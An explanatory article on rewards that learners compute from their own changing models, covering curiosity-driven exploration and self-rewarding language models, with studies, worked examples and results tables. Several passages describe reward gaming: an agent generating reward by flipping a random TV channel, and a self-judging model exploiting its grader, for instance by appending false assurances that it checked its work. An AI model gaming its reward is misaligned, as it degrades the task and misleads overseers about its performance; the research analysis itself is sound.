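# Rewards computed from the learner's own changing model: curiosity and self-judging language models

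## How a learner can compute its own reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that actions that brought high rewards become more likely. Usually the reward comes from something that training doesn't change, such as the rules of a game or the answer key to a set of math problems. A self-computed reward is one that the program calculates from its own current parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or from its own outputs, so the reward changes as the program learns.

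Curious agents and self-judging language models both compute their own reward. A curious agent computes it from how well its internal model of the world predicts what happens next. A language model can compute it from the grade it gives its own answer, or from the probability it assigned to the words it wrote. Work on curious agents dates from the early 1990s and self-scored language models from the 2020s, but in both cases training on the reward changes the model that computes it.

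### Policy, reward and update

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called an agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action. The rule that links states to actions is the policy, now usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates these parts with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, because that pattern brought more reward.

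In the policy update, the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to maximize total reward over time, often with later rewards counting for less. The methods most common for language models raise the probability of actions that did better than expected and lower the probability of those that did worse. The calculation uses only the reward's numerical value, so it works the same way whether the reward came from a thermometer, a human judge or the agent itself.

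Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that every reward signal arises inside the organism. The usual diagram of reinforcement learning suggests otherwise, because it puts the "critic", the source of the reward signal, in the agent's environment. But Barto takes the agent to be only the component of an animal or robot that learns from reward. Its environment therefore includes the rest of the body, where the critic sits, much as a brain's reward system does. A reward for novelty thus fits the theory as well as a reward for food. Barto notes that novelty and surprise are unusual in that they depend on what the organism has already learned.

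That peculiarity does not fit the standard account well. Lambert describes the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning as a static part of the environment that the agent's designer cannot change. The mathematics requires only a function that turns states into numbers, so both accounts can use it, but difficulties arise when that function changes.

### World models

A world model is the part of an agent that predicts what the agent will observe after an action. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) does not require it to take a particular form. It may be a neural network, a memory store, or a set of written hypotheses that the agent revises as evidence arrives. In the simplest case, the training algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its prediction error, which is the distance between the prediction and the actual observation.

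Suppose the thermostat also had a world model. The room is at 65°F, the heater goes on, and the untrained model predicts that the temperature will stay at 65. It rises to 67, an error of two degrees. A few hundred trials later, the model predicts 66.9 in the same situation, an error of 0.1 degrees. An engineer could use this model for planning, or could use its prediction error as a reward for the thermostat. The step from 65 to 67 would then earn 2 early in training and 0.1 later, even though the room behaved identically and the original reward for staying near 70°F would be the same both times.

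### Training a language model after pretraining

A language model is a policy whose actions are pieces of text. Given a prompt and the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats. Pretraining sets these probabilities by having the model predict the next token across trillions of tokens of existing text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains that the pretrained model is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions, so developers next fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good responses. Reinforcement learning comes after that, and it usually treats the whole answer as one action that earns one reward. A single sampled attempt at a task is called a rollout.

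The reward can come from people. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to score answers so that the difference between the two scores predicts which answer the annotators preferred. For mathematics and code, a short program can often provide a firmer reward. It compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. For tasks with no such check, developers can ask another language model to compare the answers or to mark them against written principles. A major reason to do so is price, since Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a machine comparison less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but not very biased, while machine judgments are consistent but biased. One known bias is that language models prefer their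 own responses to those of other models, which matters a good deal when a model judges its own answers.

A few pieces of machinery recur throughout the research on self-computed rewards.

Many current methods sample several answers to one prompt and compare them. The best known, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct, that answer gets about +1.7 and each of the others gets about −0.6. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

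A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. It measures how much each answer's probability has risen or fallen relative to a frozen copy of the model, and adjusts the model being trained so that the better answer gains more than the worse one. The algorithm is the same whoever marked the pairs, so a model can mark the pairs for its own training.

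**Entropy and confidence.** Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. Using natural logarithms, it is 0.69 when two possible next words have a 50% chance each, and 0.33 when they have 90% and 10%. Low entropy means high confidence only in the sense that the model concentrates its probability on few options, and it can put 99% on a wrong answer.

**The penalty for moving away.** Reward training can pull a model so far from its starting point that it writes nonsense which happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, training maximizes

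expected reward − β × KL(current model ‖ reference model),

where the reference model is a frozen earlier version and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from the reference's. A larger β means a shorter leash. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty, Lambert reports, partly because checkable rewards proved less prone to this sort of exploitation. That reason rests on the quality of the checker and does not automatically extend to a reward that the model computes for itself.

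### Rewards with the learner inside them

An ordinary reward can be written R(outcome), where the outcome is whatever reaches the scorer, such as a room temperature, a finished proof, or a program that passes or fails its tests. A self-computed reward is R(outcome, θ_t), where θ_t is the learner's parameters at training step t.

The extra symbol is easy to find in the formulas that researchers use. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, collect a number of rewards that a language model can generate without any correct answers to hand. One of the simplest is the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer:

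r(x, y) = (1/|y|) × Σ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t).

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, |y| its length in tokens, and π_θ the model in training. The reward depends on the learner's own parameters. If the model gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.5, the answer earns −0.69. If later training raises those probabilities to 0.8, the same answer earns −0.22, even though its correctness hasn't changed.

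A majority-vote reward also depends on the current model, though less visibly. The model attempts a problem many times, and each attempt earns 1 if it matches the most common final answer and 0 otherwise. The score includes no probability, but the current model produces all the votes, so an answer of 15 that earns 0 in the first week of training can earn 1 in the third.

A reward is *nonstationary* if the same outcome earns a different reward later, and *self-referential* if the scorer is the model being trained. A reward can have either property alone, or neither. A company that refits its reward model every month on new human comparisons gives its language model a reward that is nonstationary but not self-referential, because the reward model is a separate network. If the judge is instead a frozen copy of the language model, taken before training starts, the reward is R(outcome, θ_0), which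 has neither property because the copy is never updated. This judge may share all the mistakes the learner started with, but it does not share the ones the learner picks up during training.

Rewards can also be self-referential to different degrees. A curious agent usually has a separate policy and world model, and the world model scores the results of the policy's actions. A language model that grades its own answers uses the same weights to write and to grade, so training it to write better also changes how it grades.

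R(outcome, θ_t) is a fixed function of two inputs, and it only seems to change if we ignore the second, the learner's parameters. Barto takes a similar approach to keep curiosity within the standard theory, counting the organism's knowledge as part of the state. But the state then includes every parameter of the learner, and the learner hardly ever visits the same state twice during training. Experimenters also still have a practical problem, because a reward of 0.8 on Tuesday may not mean the same thing as a reward of 0.8 on Friday.

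Ordinary training also depends on the learner in some ways. Under GRPO, a correct answer gets +1.7 when it is the only one in a group of four, and about +0.6 when three of the four are correct. The penalty for moving away from the reference model is also a function of θ_t. Neither makes the reward self-computed in the sense used here. The answer key still determines which answers are correct, and the learner's parameters affect only how much weight each grade gets. The penalty measures distance from a fixed model.

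### Two ways to move the reward

When a learner computes its reward from its own model, learning can change the reward even if the system's behavior stays the same. As the thermostat's world model improves, a familiar event stops producing reward. A language model that becomes more confident in a phrase will give that phrase a higher reward.

The learner can also change its reward by acting, which changes the scorer's input. Every reinforcement learner does this, and ordinary rewards are designed to encourage it; for example, the thermostat gets more reward by heating the room. When the reward is self-computed, the same pressure can lead the learner to exploit flaws in the scorer. A curious agent rewarded for prediction error may stay in front of a random display, which it can never learn to predict. A self-judging model may start ending every answer with an assurance that it has checked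 the working, if its grading favours such endings.

In practice, the learner's behaviour and its scorer are hard to separate, because the learner's actions supply the data that trains the scorer. If an agent never opens a certain door, its world model gets no data about the room behind it, and its prediction error for that room stays large. If a language model nearly always samples one style of answer, it gets little training in writing or judging any other. An experimenter therefore cannot tell from a rising reward alone whether the behaviour improved, the scorer changed, or the learner found something that the scorer overrates.

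Designs also differ in what they compare the reward with. Amayuelas and colleagues reserve "curiosity" for systems that predict how the environment responds to their actions, which excludes scores that a language model computes over its own text. The table lists four rewards on that basis. Learning progress, a later refinement of the prediction-error reward, rewards the fall in prediction error rather than the error itself.

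| Reward | What it scores | What it scores it against |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | The world model's forecast of the next observation | The observation that then arrives |
| Learning progress | The improvement in the world model's forecasts | Observations, with the model's earlier error as the baseline |
| Confidence | An answer the language model wrote | The probabilities the same model gives to that answer or its alternatives |
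| Self-given grade | An answer the language model wrote | The same model's judgment when asked to grade it |

Critics of these rewards worry about three failures. The first is drift, where the scorer changes during training until a high score no longer means what it did at the start. The second is gaming, where the learner finds behaviour that raises the score without doing the intended task any better. The third is reinforced error, which can happen even if the scorer stays fixed and the learner finds no exploit. If the learner and the scorer make the same mistake, the mistake earns reward, and each update makes it more likely.

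## The case for curiosity as a reward

An agent can learn from reward only if it comes across some. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) put an agent in a maze from the video game Doom and gave it a reward of 1 for finding a vest and 0 for everything else. In the hardest version, the shortest route to the vest takes about 350 steps. An agent that explored by occasionally moving at random never reached the vest, so it had no reward to learn from.

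A curiosity reward can arrive at every step. Researchers hope that the agent will see more of the maze and find the vest sooner, and that its world model will help it plan for goals set after it has explored. An agent should stop earning reward for what it already knows, so the researchers who developed this reward wanted it to change, even though critics worry about drift.

### Reward for prediction error

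The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, then at the Technical University of Munich, proposed the first curiosity reward in 1990. Engineers at the time often trained world models on the results of random actions, a method that spends as much time on familiar situations as on new ones. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an alternative in which the controller (the part of the system that picks actions) receives reward whenever the world model's prediction differs from the observation.

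The controller then repeats actions that lead to bad predictions. Each repeat trains the world model, so its predictions usually improve and the reward shrinks. Schmidhuber called this stage boredom. Once the reward has faded, the controller moves on to parts of the environment that the model still predicts badly.

The scheme assumes that the world model will improve wherever its error is large. Schmidhuber pointed out that this assumption fails when the environment is partly random. A model can't learn to predict a fair coin, so an agent rewarded for the model's error can keep tossing one indefinitely. A process that is regular but too complicated for the model has the same effect. Researchers now call the attraction to randomness the noisy-TV problem, after the example of a television showing static.

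Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, describe where the reward ends up. Suppose the reward is the negative logarithm of the probability that the world model gave to what actually happened. Its average for a given state and action is

average reward = H(world) + KL(world ‖ model).

H(world) is the entropy of the real outcome, and the KL term measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Learning can reduce the KL term to zero but cannot change the entropy, so a model with exactly the right odds for a fair coin still produces an average reward of 0.69 per toss.

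### Reward for learning progress

Schmidhuber's second design, from 1991, rewards improvement in the world model's predictions, so large errors that never shrink should earn no reward. It tracks improvement with a confidence module, a separate network that receives the same input as the world model and estimates how reliable the prediction will be. The estimate can be the chance that the prediction is wrong or, as in Schmidhuber's experiment, the likely size of the error.

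Two further networks choose the actions. One is the controller, and the other estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation by a method named Q-learning. At every time step the system goes through the following procedure:

1. The agent takes the controller's preferred action or, some of the time, a random one.
2. The world model predicts the result. The agent acts, observes what happens, and adjusts the world model to predict better in similar situations.
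3. The agent adjusts the confidence module toward the error that the world model just made. The reward is the module's error estimate before this adjustment minus its estimate afterward, plus any external reward.
4. The agent updates the value of the action it took, using the reward and the discounted value of the situation it has reached.
5. The agent adjusts the controller toward the action that now has the highest value.

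Suppose the confidence module predicts an error of 0.40 and the actual error is 0.10. If the module moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward the actual error, the estimate falls to 0.37 and the agent receives a reward of 0.03. An error of 0.70 would have raised the estimate to 0.43 and given the agent a reward of -0.03. In a random situation, these gains and losses roughly cancel over many visits, while in a learnable one the errors keep falling, so the gains exceed the losses. Since the values in step 4 include future reward, the agent can also learn to cross familiar areas to reach a place where its model is improving.

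Schmidhuber also described a version without the confidence module. A network learns to predict how each training update will change the world model's output, and the size of the predicted change is the reward. Random observations push the output one way and then the other, so the average change is close to zero.

Schmidhuber tested the confidence module in a two-dimensional world with 100 states, whose reactions to the agent were partly random and partly deterministic. He scored the world model only on the deterministic reactions, since the random ones were unpredictable. The model's error fell up to 10 times faster than under random search, because the curious agent soon concentrated on the states where its model could still improve. The tenfold speedup is a best case in a very small world, but the test did include the randomness that had made the first design fail.

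In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) turned the idea into a general theory. The reward is how much learning improves the agent's world model, with the old and new versions both tested on the agent's whole history. One measure of the model's quality is how few bits it takes to store the model together with the corrections to its predictions. A dark room is boring because the model soon predicts it perfectly, and a screen of static is boring because the model never gets better at predicting it. Schmidhuber argued that the same principle explains infant play, science, art and jokes, a claim that goes far beyond what experiments in small artificial worlds can support. He also noted that one can always design an environment where curiosity makes an agent do worse at its external task.

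### An example with two rooms

Two rooms each have a display. The display in the learnable room always shows 1, while the one in the coin room shows 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The world model starts with a prediction of 0.5 for both rooms, and after each visit it moves its prediction for that room halfway toward the number it observed. The error reward is the distance between the prediction and the number displayed. The progress reward is how much the update reduces the model's average error on the room's next display.

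| Visit | Learnable room: error reward | Learnable room: progress reward | Coin | Coin room: error reward | Coin room: progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | Heads | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.125 | Tails | 0.750 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.063 | Tails | 0.375 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.031 | Heads | 0.813 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.016 | Heads | 0.406 | 0 |
| Total | 0.969 | 0.484 | | 2.844 | 0 |

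The progress reward in the coin room is exactly zero because any prediction between 0 and 1 has an average error of 0.5 on a fair coin. An agent given the error reward will come to prefer the coin room. With the progress reward, it will prefer the learnable room until it has little left to learn there, and then neither room gives it much reward. But the table uses the coin's true odds, which the agent doesn't know.

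### The return to prediction error, 2017–2018

Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. They went back to rewarding prediction error and tried to avoid the noisy-TV problem by changing what the world model predicts. In their example, an agent watches leaves move in a breeze. A model that predicts every pixel will always get the leaves wrong, even though they make no difference to the agent.

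Their system converts each image into a list of numbers, its features. A network learns these features by looking at two successive images and working out which action the agent took between them. Leaves are no help with that task, so the features have no reason to include them. The world model then predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and the reward is

r_t = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖².

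Here φ(s_{t+1}) stands for the features of the next image, φ̂(s_{t+1}) for the world model's prediction of those features, and η for a constant that sets the scale of the reward. The squared double bars give the sum of the squared differences between the features and the prediction. Both depend on networks that are still training, so the reward for the same transition can change as those networks learn.

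Pathak and colleagues tested this by replacing 40% of the agent's view with white noise in a version of the Doom maze where the vest was 270 steps away. The agent with learned features still got a perfect score. An agent that predicted raw pixels had solved the same maze without the noise but did much worse with it. In the 350-step version, 66% of runs with learned features got a perfect score, and no run with pixel predictions succeeded. When the team replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, no agent found the vest, so having some reward at every step is not enough.

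An agent trained on curiosity alone got through more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and learned to dodge and kill enemies. It was stopped by a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. The researchers then moved the trained agent to the third level, where it covered an average distance of 319 without further training. After more training there on curiosity alone, the distance fell to 98. The agent could not get past a hard section, and the part before it had become predictable, so the agent received almost no reward and its skills decayed, which the researchers compared to boredom.

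Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, ran the method in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents received no external reward during training. The researchers also hid the signal that marks the end of a game, since in some games an agent can score well just by staying alive. With learned features, the curious agents outscored randomly acting ones in 75% of the Atari games. The figure was 70% with features from a network whose random weights never changed, which leaves the world model as the only moving part of the reward. With more computing power, one agent found 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.*

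The design of the games partly explains these scores. In *Breakout*, a player uses a ball to knock out bricks. Each hit makes the pattern of bricks less familiar, and losing the last life brings back the starting pattern, which the world model already predicts well. A curious agent therefore earns more reward by keeping the ball in play. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers lay out games so that novelty leads players toward the goal. In games where novelty did not lead there, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

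The researchers saw no noisy-TV problem in the games, so they built a test for it. An agent in a nine-room maze received a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room. Agents with only this reward never got there, while agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to get there every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the farthest room consistently.

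Learned features can filter out static that plays whatever the agent does, but in this version of the noisy TV the agent has a remote control that changes the channel. If the picture changes, the agent probably pressed the button, so the picture helps to identify the action and the features have to include it. The new channel is chosen at random, so the world model can never predict it. The agent can therefore produce its own reward at will by changing channels, while learning nothing about the maze.

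### Separating noise from ignorance

If the agent could estimate how much of its error is irreducible noise, it could subtract that amount from the reward. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach. It divides the expected squared error into noise, bias and variance. Noise comes from the environment. Bias is error that remains because the model fits the pattern poorly. Variance depends on which data the model happens to have seen, so more experience reduces it. A curious agent should look for variance, but it can observe only the total error.

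One curiosity method uses a world model that predicts both the average outcome and how much outcomes will vary around it. The reward is the squared error minus a multiple of the predicted variation. In a test without actions, a network saw a handwritten 0 or 1 and had to predict a second image. A 0 always led to the same image again, and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. A reward based on error alone stayed much higher for the random digits, but subtracting the predicted variation made the rewards for the two cases equal. In a small grid world with an action-controlled television, only the agent with the subtraction explored much of the grid. The method still leaves bias in the reward, and it can also subtract too much. If the network treats a difficult but learnable pattern as noise, the agent loses the reward for returning to it.

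Jarrett and colleagues start from a different observation, illustrated by a bet on a die. A player who bets on 6 and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can see afterward that the die must have landed on another number. Anyone who understands the game could work out the result from that fact. The researchers' system therefore learns a summary of the unpredictable part of each event and gives it to the world model as an extra input. The reward is high when the model still cannot reconstruct the outcome.

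A second term in the reward keeps the summary independent of the state and the action. Otherwise, the summary could contain the whole outcome, and the reward would vanish before the agent had learned anything. With this term, the reward in principle falls to zero even in a random environment. The technique improved an existing curiosity method's exploration in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game where rewards are rare, when the researchers made the controls randomly repeat earlier actions.

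### Why learning progress is hard to measure

Learning progress is the difference between two average errors, which the agent can only estimate from samples. Each visit to the coin room gives it a single toss. If it compares its old and new predictions on that toss, the error will almost certainly have fallen, because the world model has just been updated toward that outcome. In the two-room example, each update moves the prediction halfway to the outcome, so each toss appears to halve the error. The progress rewards in the coin room are then 0.250, 0.375, 0.188, 0.406 and 0.203. They total 1.42, about three times the total for the learnable room, so the agent would again prefer the coin room.

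Averaging over many visits reduces this problem but takes longer, and some noise remains. In cybertronai's *curiosity-three-regions*, an unofficial reconstruction of the 1991 idea, the reward is the drop in average error from the previous 50 errors to the latest 50, or zero if the average rose. In a purely random region, the agent still receives an average reward of about 0.04 despite making no progress. In one run of 5,000 steps, the agent visited the learnable region 2,142 times, the random region 1,665 times and an easy region that it soon mastered 1,193 times.

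Testing the old and new models on all past data, as the 2010 theory requires, would give a better measure. But each test takes longer as the history grows, and Schmidhuber acknowledged that practical systems had used only parts of it.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, found a way to approximate progress over the whole history at a fixed cost per step. They begin with a reward for every fall in error, on every past observation, each time the world model updates. Suppose the error on one observation is 5 at first, 3 after an update, and 2 at the end of training. The agent earns 2 and then 1, for a total of 3, which is the first error minus the last. The errors in between always cancel. If late rewards count as much as early ones, the agent can therefore use

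reward = current error − error at the end of training.

The final error is unknown during training, but if the model learns all it can, only the error it cannot reduce remains. Bhaskara and Wang train a second network, the critic, to estimate the final error from the world model's error just after each update. If the critic's estimate for a random event is too low, the reward stays high and the agent returns to the event, which gives the critic more data to correct its estimate. Schmidhuber's 1990 reward is the special case in which the final error is zero.

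The critic needs small updates, because with the halfway steps of the two-room example, the error on a coin toss would average 0.25 after an update, half the true figure.

The test world was a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the learnable half had a fixed pattern of 200 binary pixels, and each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The table shows the world model's average error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps and the share of the last 5,000 steps that the agent spent there. All figures are averages over five runs.

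| Reward | Final error, learnable half | Late time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Current error minus the true noise level | 1.74 | 95% |
| Current error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 | 71% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 43% |
| One-step progress on the same observation | 2.94 | 32% |
| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 59% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |

The agent that received prediction error as its reward moved to the random half and stayed there. Rewarding one-step progress worked much better but still did worse than random movement, which is a strong baseline in a grid without walls. Bhaskara and Wang compared errors on a single observation and set negative rewards to zero, whereas Schmidhuber's 1991 design averages errors in its confidence module and lets negative changes cancel positive ones. Their result therefore does not quite refute his design.

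They attribute the critic's success to steering the agent toward cells where the model can improve. The agents' visits late in training only partly support this explanation. A simpler critic, which stored a separate estimate for each cell, reached an error of 1.91 although its agent spent only 32% of the last 5,000 steps in the learnable half. An agent given a bonus for rarely visited cells spent 59% of those steps there, but the resulting error was three times as large. The method has been run only in this grid world, so its value in environments with rich images or complicated movement is unknown.

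### Learning progress without training updates

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, tried to measure progress using a sequence model as the world model. They trained it on records from many environments, then kept its parameters fixed during exploration. Such a model can still predict better as it receives more observations from a new environment, because the observations become part of its input. This is called in-context learning. One can measure what an observation contributed by comparing the model's predictions with and without it, which requires no further training.

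The ideal reward for this purpose is information gain, the amount that an observation reveals about the hidden rules of the current environment. Elmoznino and colleagues studied environments where events are partly random and each state depends on the one before. They proved that no reward built from a finite number of the frozen model's predictions equals information gain, on average, in all such environments. They also proved that two progress rewards approach information gain in long trials if each result depends only on the current action and the hidden rules, so that actions can reveal something about the environment but cannot affect later results.

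A robot pushing a box across a floor illustrates the reason for the restriction. One way to measure progress is to test how well the updated model predicts the last push. This requires starting again from the box's old position while keeping what the model has just learned. A frozen sequence model offers no general way to do this, because it continues from the box's current position, and its new knowledge exists only in the record that led there.

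The other way is to ask how much an observation improves later predictions. But knowing where the box is now helps to predict where it will be after the next push, even for someone who already knows all the physics. On average, this reward equals

information about the rules + help from knowing the current state − information that later observations don't also provide.

The subtracted part disappears in long trials because later observations eventually establish the rules. Knowing the current state still helps, so the reward favors observations that are useful for predicting the next moment but reveal nothing new about how the environment works.

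Neither difficulty arises in the code-breaking game Mastermind, where the feedback on a guess depends only on the guess and the secret code. To measure how well the updated model would have predicted the last feedback, one adds the same guess to its input again and reads off the probability it gives to the same feedback. The last feedback helps predict the next only through what it reveals about the code.

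Elmoznino and colleagues ran their experiments only in environments of this kind: Mastermind, a task where the agent estimates an unknown function from noisy measurements, and Alchemy, where it works out how potions transform stones. Rewarding prediction error worked well in the versions of Mastermind and Alchemy without noise. With noise, agents given this reward did worse than random ones in all three environments, while both progress rewards still worked. In the function task, the prediction-error reward rose during training as the data the agent collected became less useful.

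Freezing the model ensures that the same sequence of observations always earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't drift as ordinary curiosity rewards do. But a frozen model cannot adapt to the agent, so one trained on the results of random actions may predict poorly when a curious agent starts choosing unusual ones. The paper suggests training the model and the agent together to correct this, but warns that the reward would then change during training and could make learning unstable.

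## The case for letting a language model judge itself

After every action, a curious agent receives an observation that can prove its world model wrong. A language model that grades its own answers gets no such outside evidence, so it is less obvious why training on those grades should help. Supporters argue that human feedback will eventually limit language models' progress, and that a model can often recognize a good answer that it would rarely write.

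### The limits of human feedback

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual method of training against a frozen reward model has two bottlenecks. First, the reward model can only be as good as the human judgments it learned from, and they think systems that surpass people will need feedback that surpasses people too. Second, a frozen reward model doesn't improve along with the language model, so one that learned to tell poor answers from fair ones may be little help once nearly every answer is good.

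Some developers use one model both to write answers and to grade them. They can ask a language model to grade an answer just as they ask it to do anything else, so training that makes it better at following instructions may also make it a better grader. Better grades would then produce better training data for the next round.

The argument shows that human feedback has a limit, but not that a model's own judgments exceed it, and the model in this experiment learned to grade partly from human rankings.

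### The self-rewarding loop

The experiment used Llama 2 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023.

1. **Seed data.** The team fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written prompts and answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. They added 1,630 examples of grading. Open Assistant has human rankings but no written grades, so a model wrote the grades, and the team kept those that put the answers in the same order as the human rankings.
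2. **New prompts.** A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts in the style of the old ones.
3. **Candidate answers.** The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
4. **Scores.** The same model graded each answer out of five, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It wrote a short justification before the total. The team ran the grading three times and took the average.
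5. **Preference pairs.** The answers with the highest and lowest scores formed a pair. If four answers scored 3.0, 4.3, 4.0 and 2.7, the pair was the 4.3 and the 2.7. The team dropped a prompt if all its answers tied.
6. **Update.** Direct preference optimization trained the model on these pairs. The new model then took over as both writer and judge, and the loop went back to step 2.

The reward in this loop changes only between rounds, because the model grades all the pairs before an update begins. The wording of the grading prompt strongly affects how often the model's grades match human rankings. Before any training on grades, they matched on 65.1% of answer pairs with the additive scale, but on only 26.6% when the prompt described five levels of quality and asked the model to choose one.

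The table shows how the model did after each round. The win rate is the share of 805 test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo. The last column gives the model's agreement with human rankings of answer pairs it had not trained on.

| Model | Latest training data | Win rate | Judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Human-written answers | not reported | 65.1% |
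| Round 1 | Human-written answers and seed grades | 9.94% | 78.7% |
| Round 2 | 3,964 self-graded pairs | 15.38% | 80.4% |
| Round 3 | 6,942 self-graded pairs | 20.44% | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled over two rounds of self-grading, and the researchers also preferred the later models in blind comparisons on 50 prompts. The model became a better judge too, although neither round included new examples of grading. One would expect this if skill at following instructions carries over to grading. But the improvement in judging was small. The two rounds of self-reward added 3.0 percentage points of agreement with human rankings, compared with 13.6 from seed grades filtered by human rankings.

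Longer answers may explain part of the rise in win rate. The average answer grew to 2.3 times its first-round length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that estimated quality tends to rise with length. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between the first and third rounds. The model also didn't supply all the judgments used in training, because the team used another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop.

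The third-round model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the leaderboard, but newer systems have long since replaced all of them. The experiment was influential because of its loop, and other researchers soon tried to fix the loop's weakest points.

### Training the judge as well as the writer

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) came from an overlapping team, which thought the first loop had neglected the model's skill as a judge. All the training data the model generated taught it to write better answers, and any improvement in its grading was a side effect. The team reasoned that if the grading doesn't improve, the answers soon stop improving too, or the model learns to exploit flaws in the grading.

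"Meta-Rewarding Language Models" has the model not only answer prompts and judge its answers but also act as a meta-judge, comparing its own judgments. For each prompt, the model writes seven answers and grades each one 11 times. For the answer whose grades vary most, the meta-judge compares the judgments two at a time, in both orders. A rating formula like the one used in chess turns the results into a ranking. The model then trains on the best and worst judgments as a preference pair, alongside the usual pairs of answers.

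The team also considered length when choosing each pair. The winner is the shortest of the answers that score close to the top, and the loser is the longest of those near the bottom.

Four rounds of training with the meta-judge raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 22.9% to 39.4%, on a test that corrects for length. The ordinary self-rewarding loop with the same length control reached 35.5%, so about three quarters of the gain did not depend on the meta-judge. On Arena-Hard, which uses harder prompts, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it.

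The judge improved only for a while. Its agreement with human rankings was 63.2% before the loop began, 66.6% after the second round and 63.0% after the fourth. Wu and colleagues suggest that agreement fell because the model's answers had drifted away from the human-written ones in the test. They also found that the meta-judge grew more biased toward high scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it picked the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on those choices raised the average score the judge gave from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. The team trained the judge only in the first two rounds. Their results support the idea that a better judge helps, but the meta-judge was the same model as the judge, and no outside check corrected it.

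### Self-judging in mathematics

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the weak results in mathematics. A single score for a long solution does not identify which step went wrong, and scores for whole solutions are unreliable. In the team's tests, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.32 when it scored complete solutions and 0.88 when it compared two candidates for the next step.

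Their model therefore judges each step as it writes. It writes six candidates for the next step, compares them in pairs, and continues from the one with the most wins. The best and worst candidates become a preference pair. If all six tie, the system goes back a step. The table gives average accuracy over six sets of math problems, before and after three rounds of self-reward.

| Model and method | Before | After |
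|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole-solution scores | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| 7B, step comparisons | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| 72B, whole-solution scores | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| 72B, step comparisons | 55.9% | 60.6% |

Comparing steps worked better at both sizes, but the averages are fragile. About four fifths of the 72B model's gain comes from solving eight more problems across two small competition sets.

Almost all of the judge's skill came from the seed data. Training on roughly 4,200 example judgments raised the 7B model's accuracy at comparing steps from 57.2% to 92.8%, and it was 92.2% after three rounds of self-reward. Those rounds needed no outside judge, but the seed data came from stronger systems. OpenAI's o1 wrote the examples, and the team kept the ones that agreed with a separate reward model trained on labeled reasoning steps.

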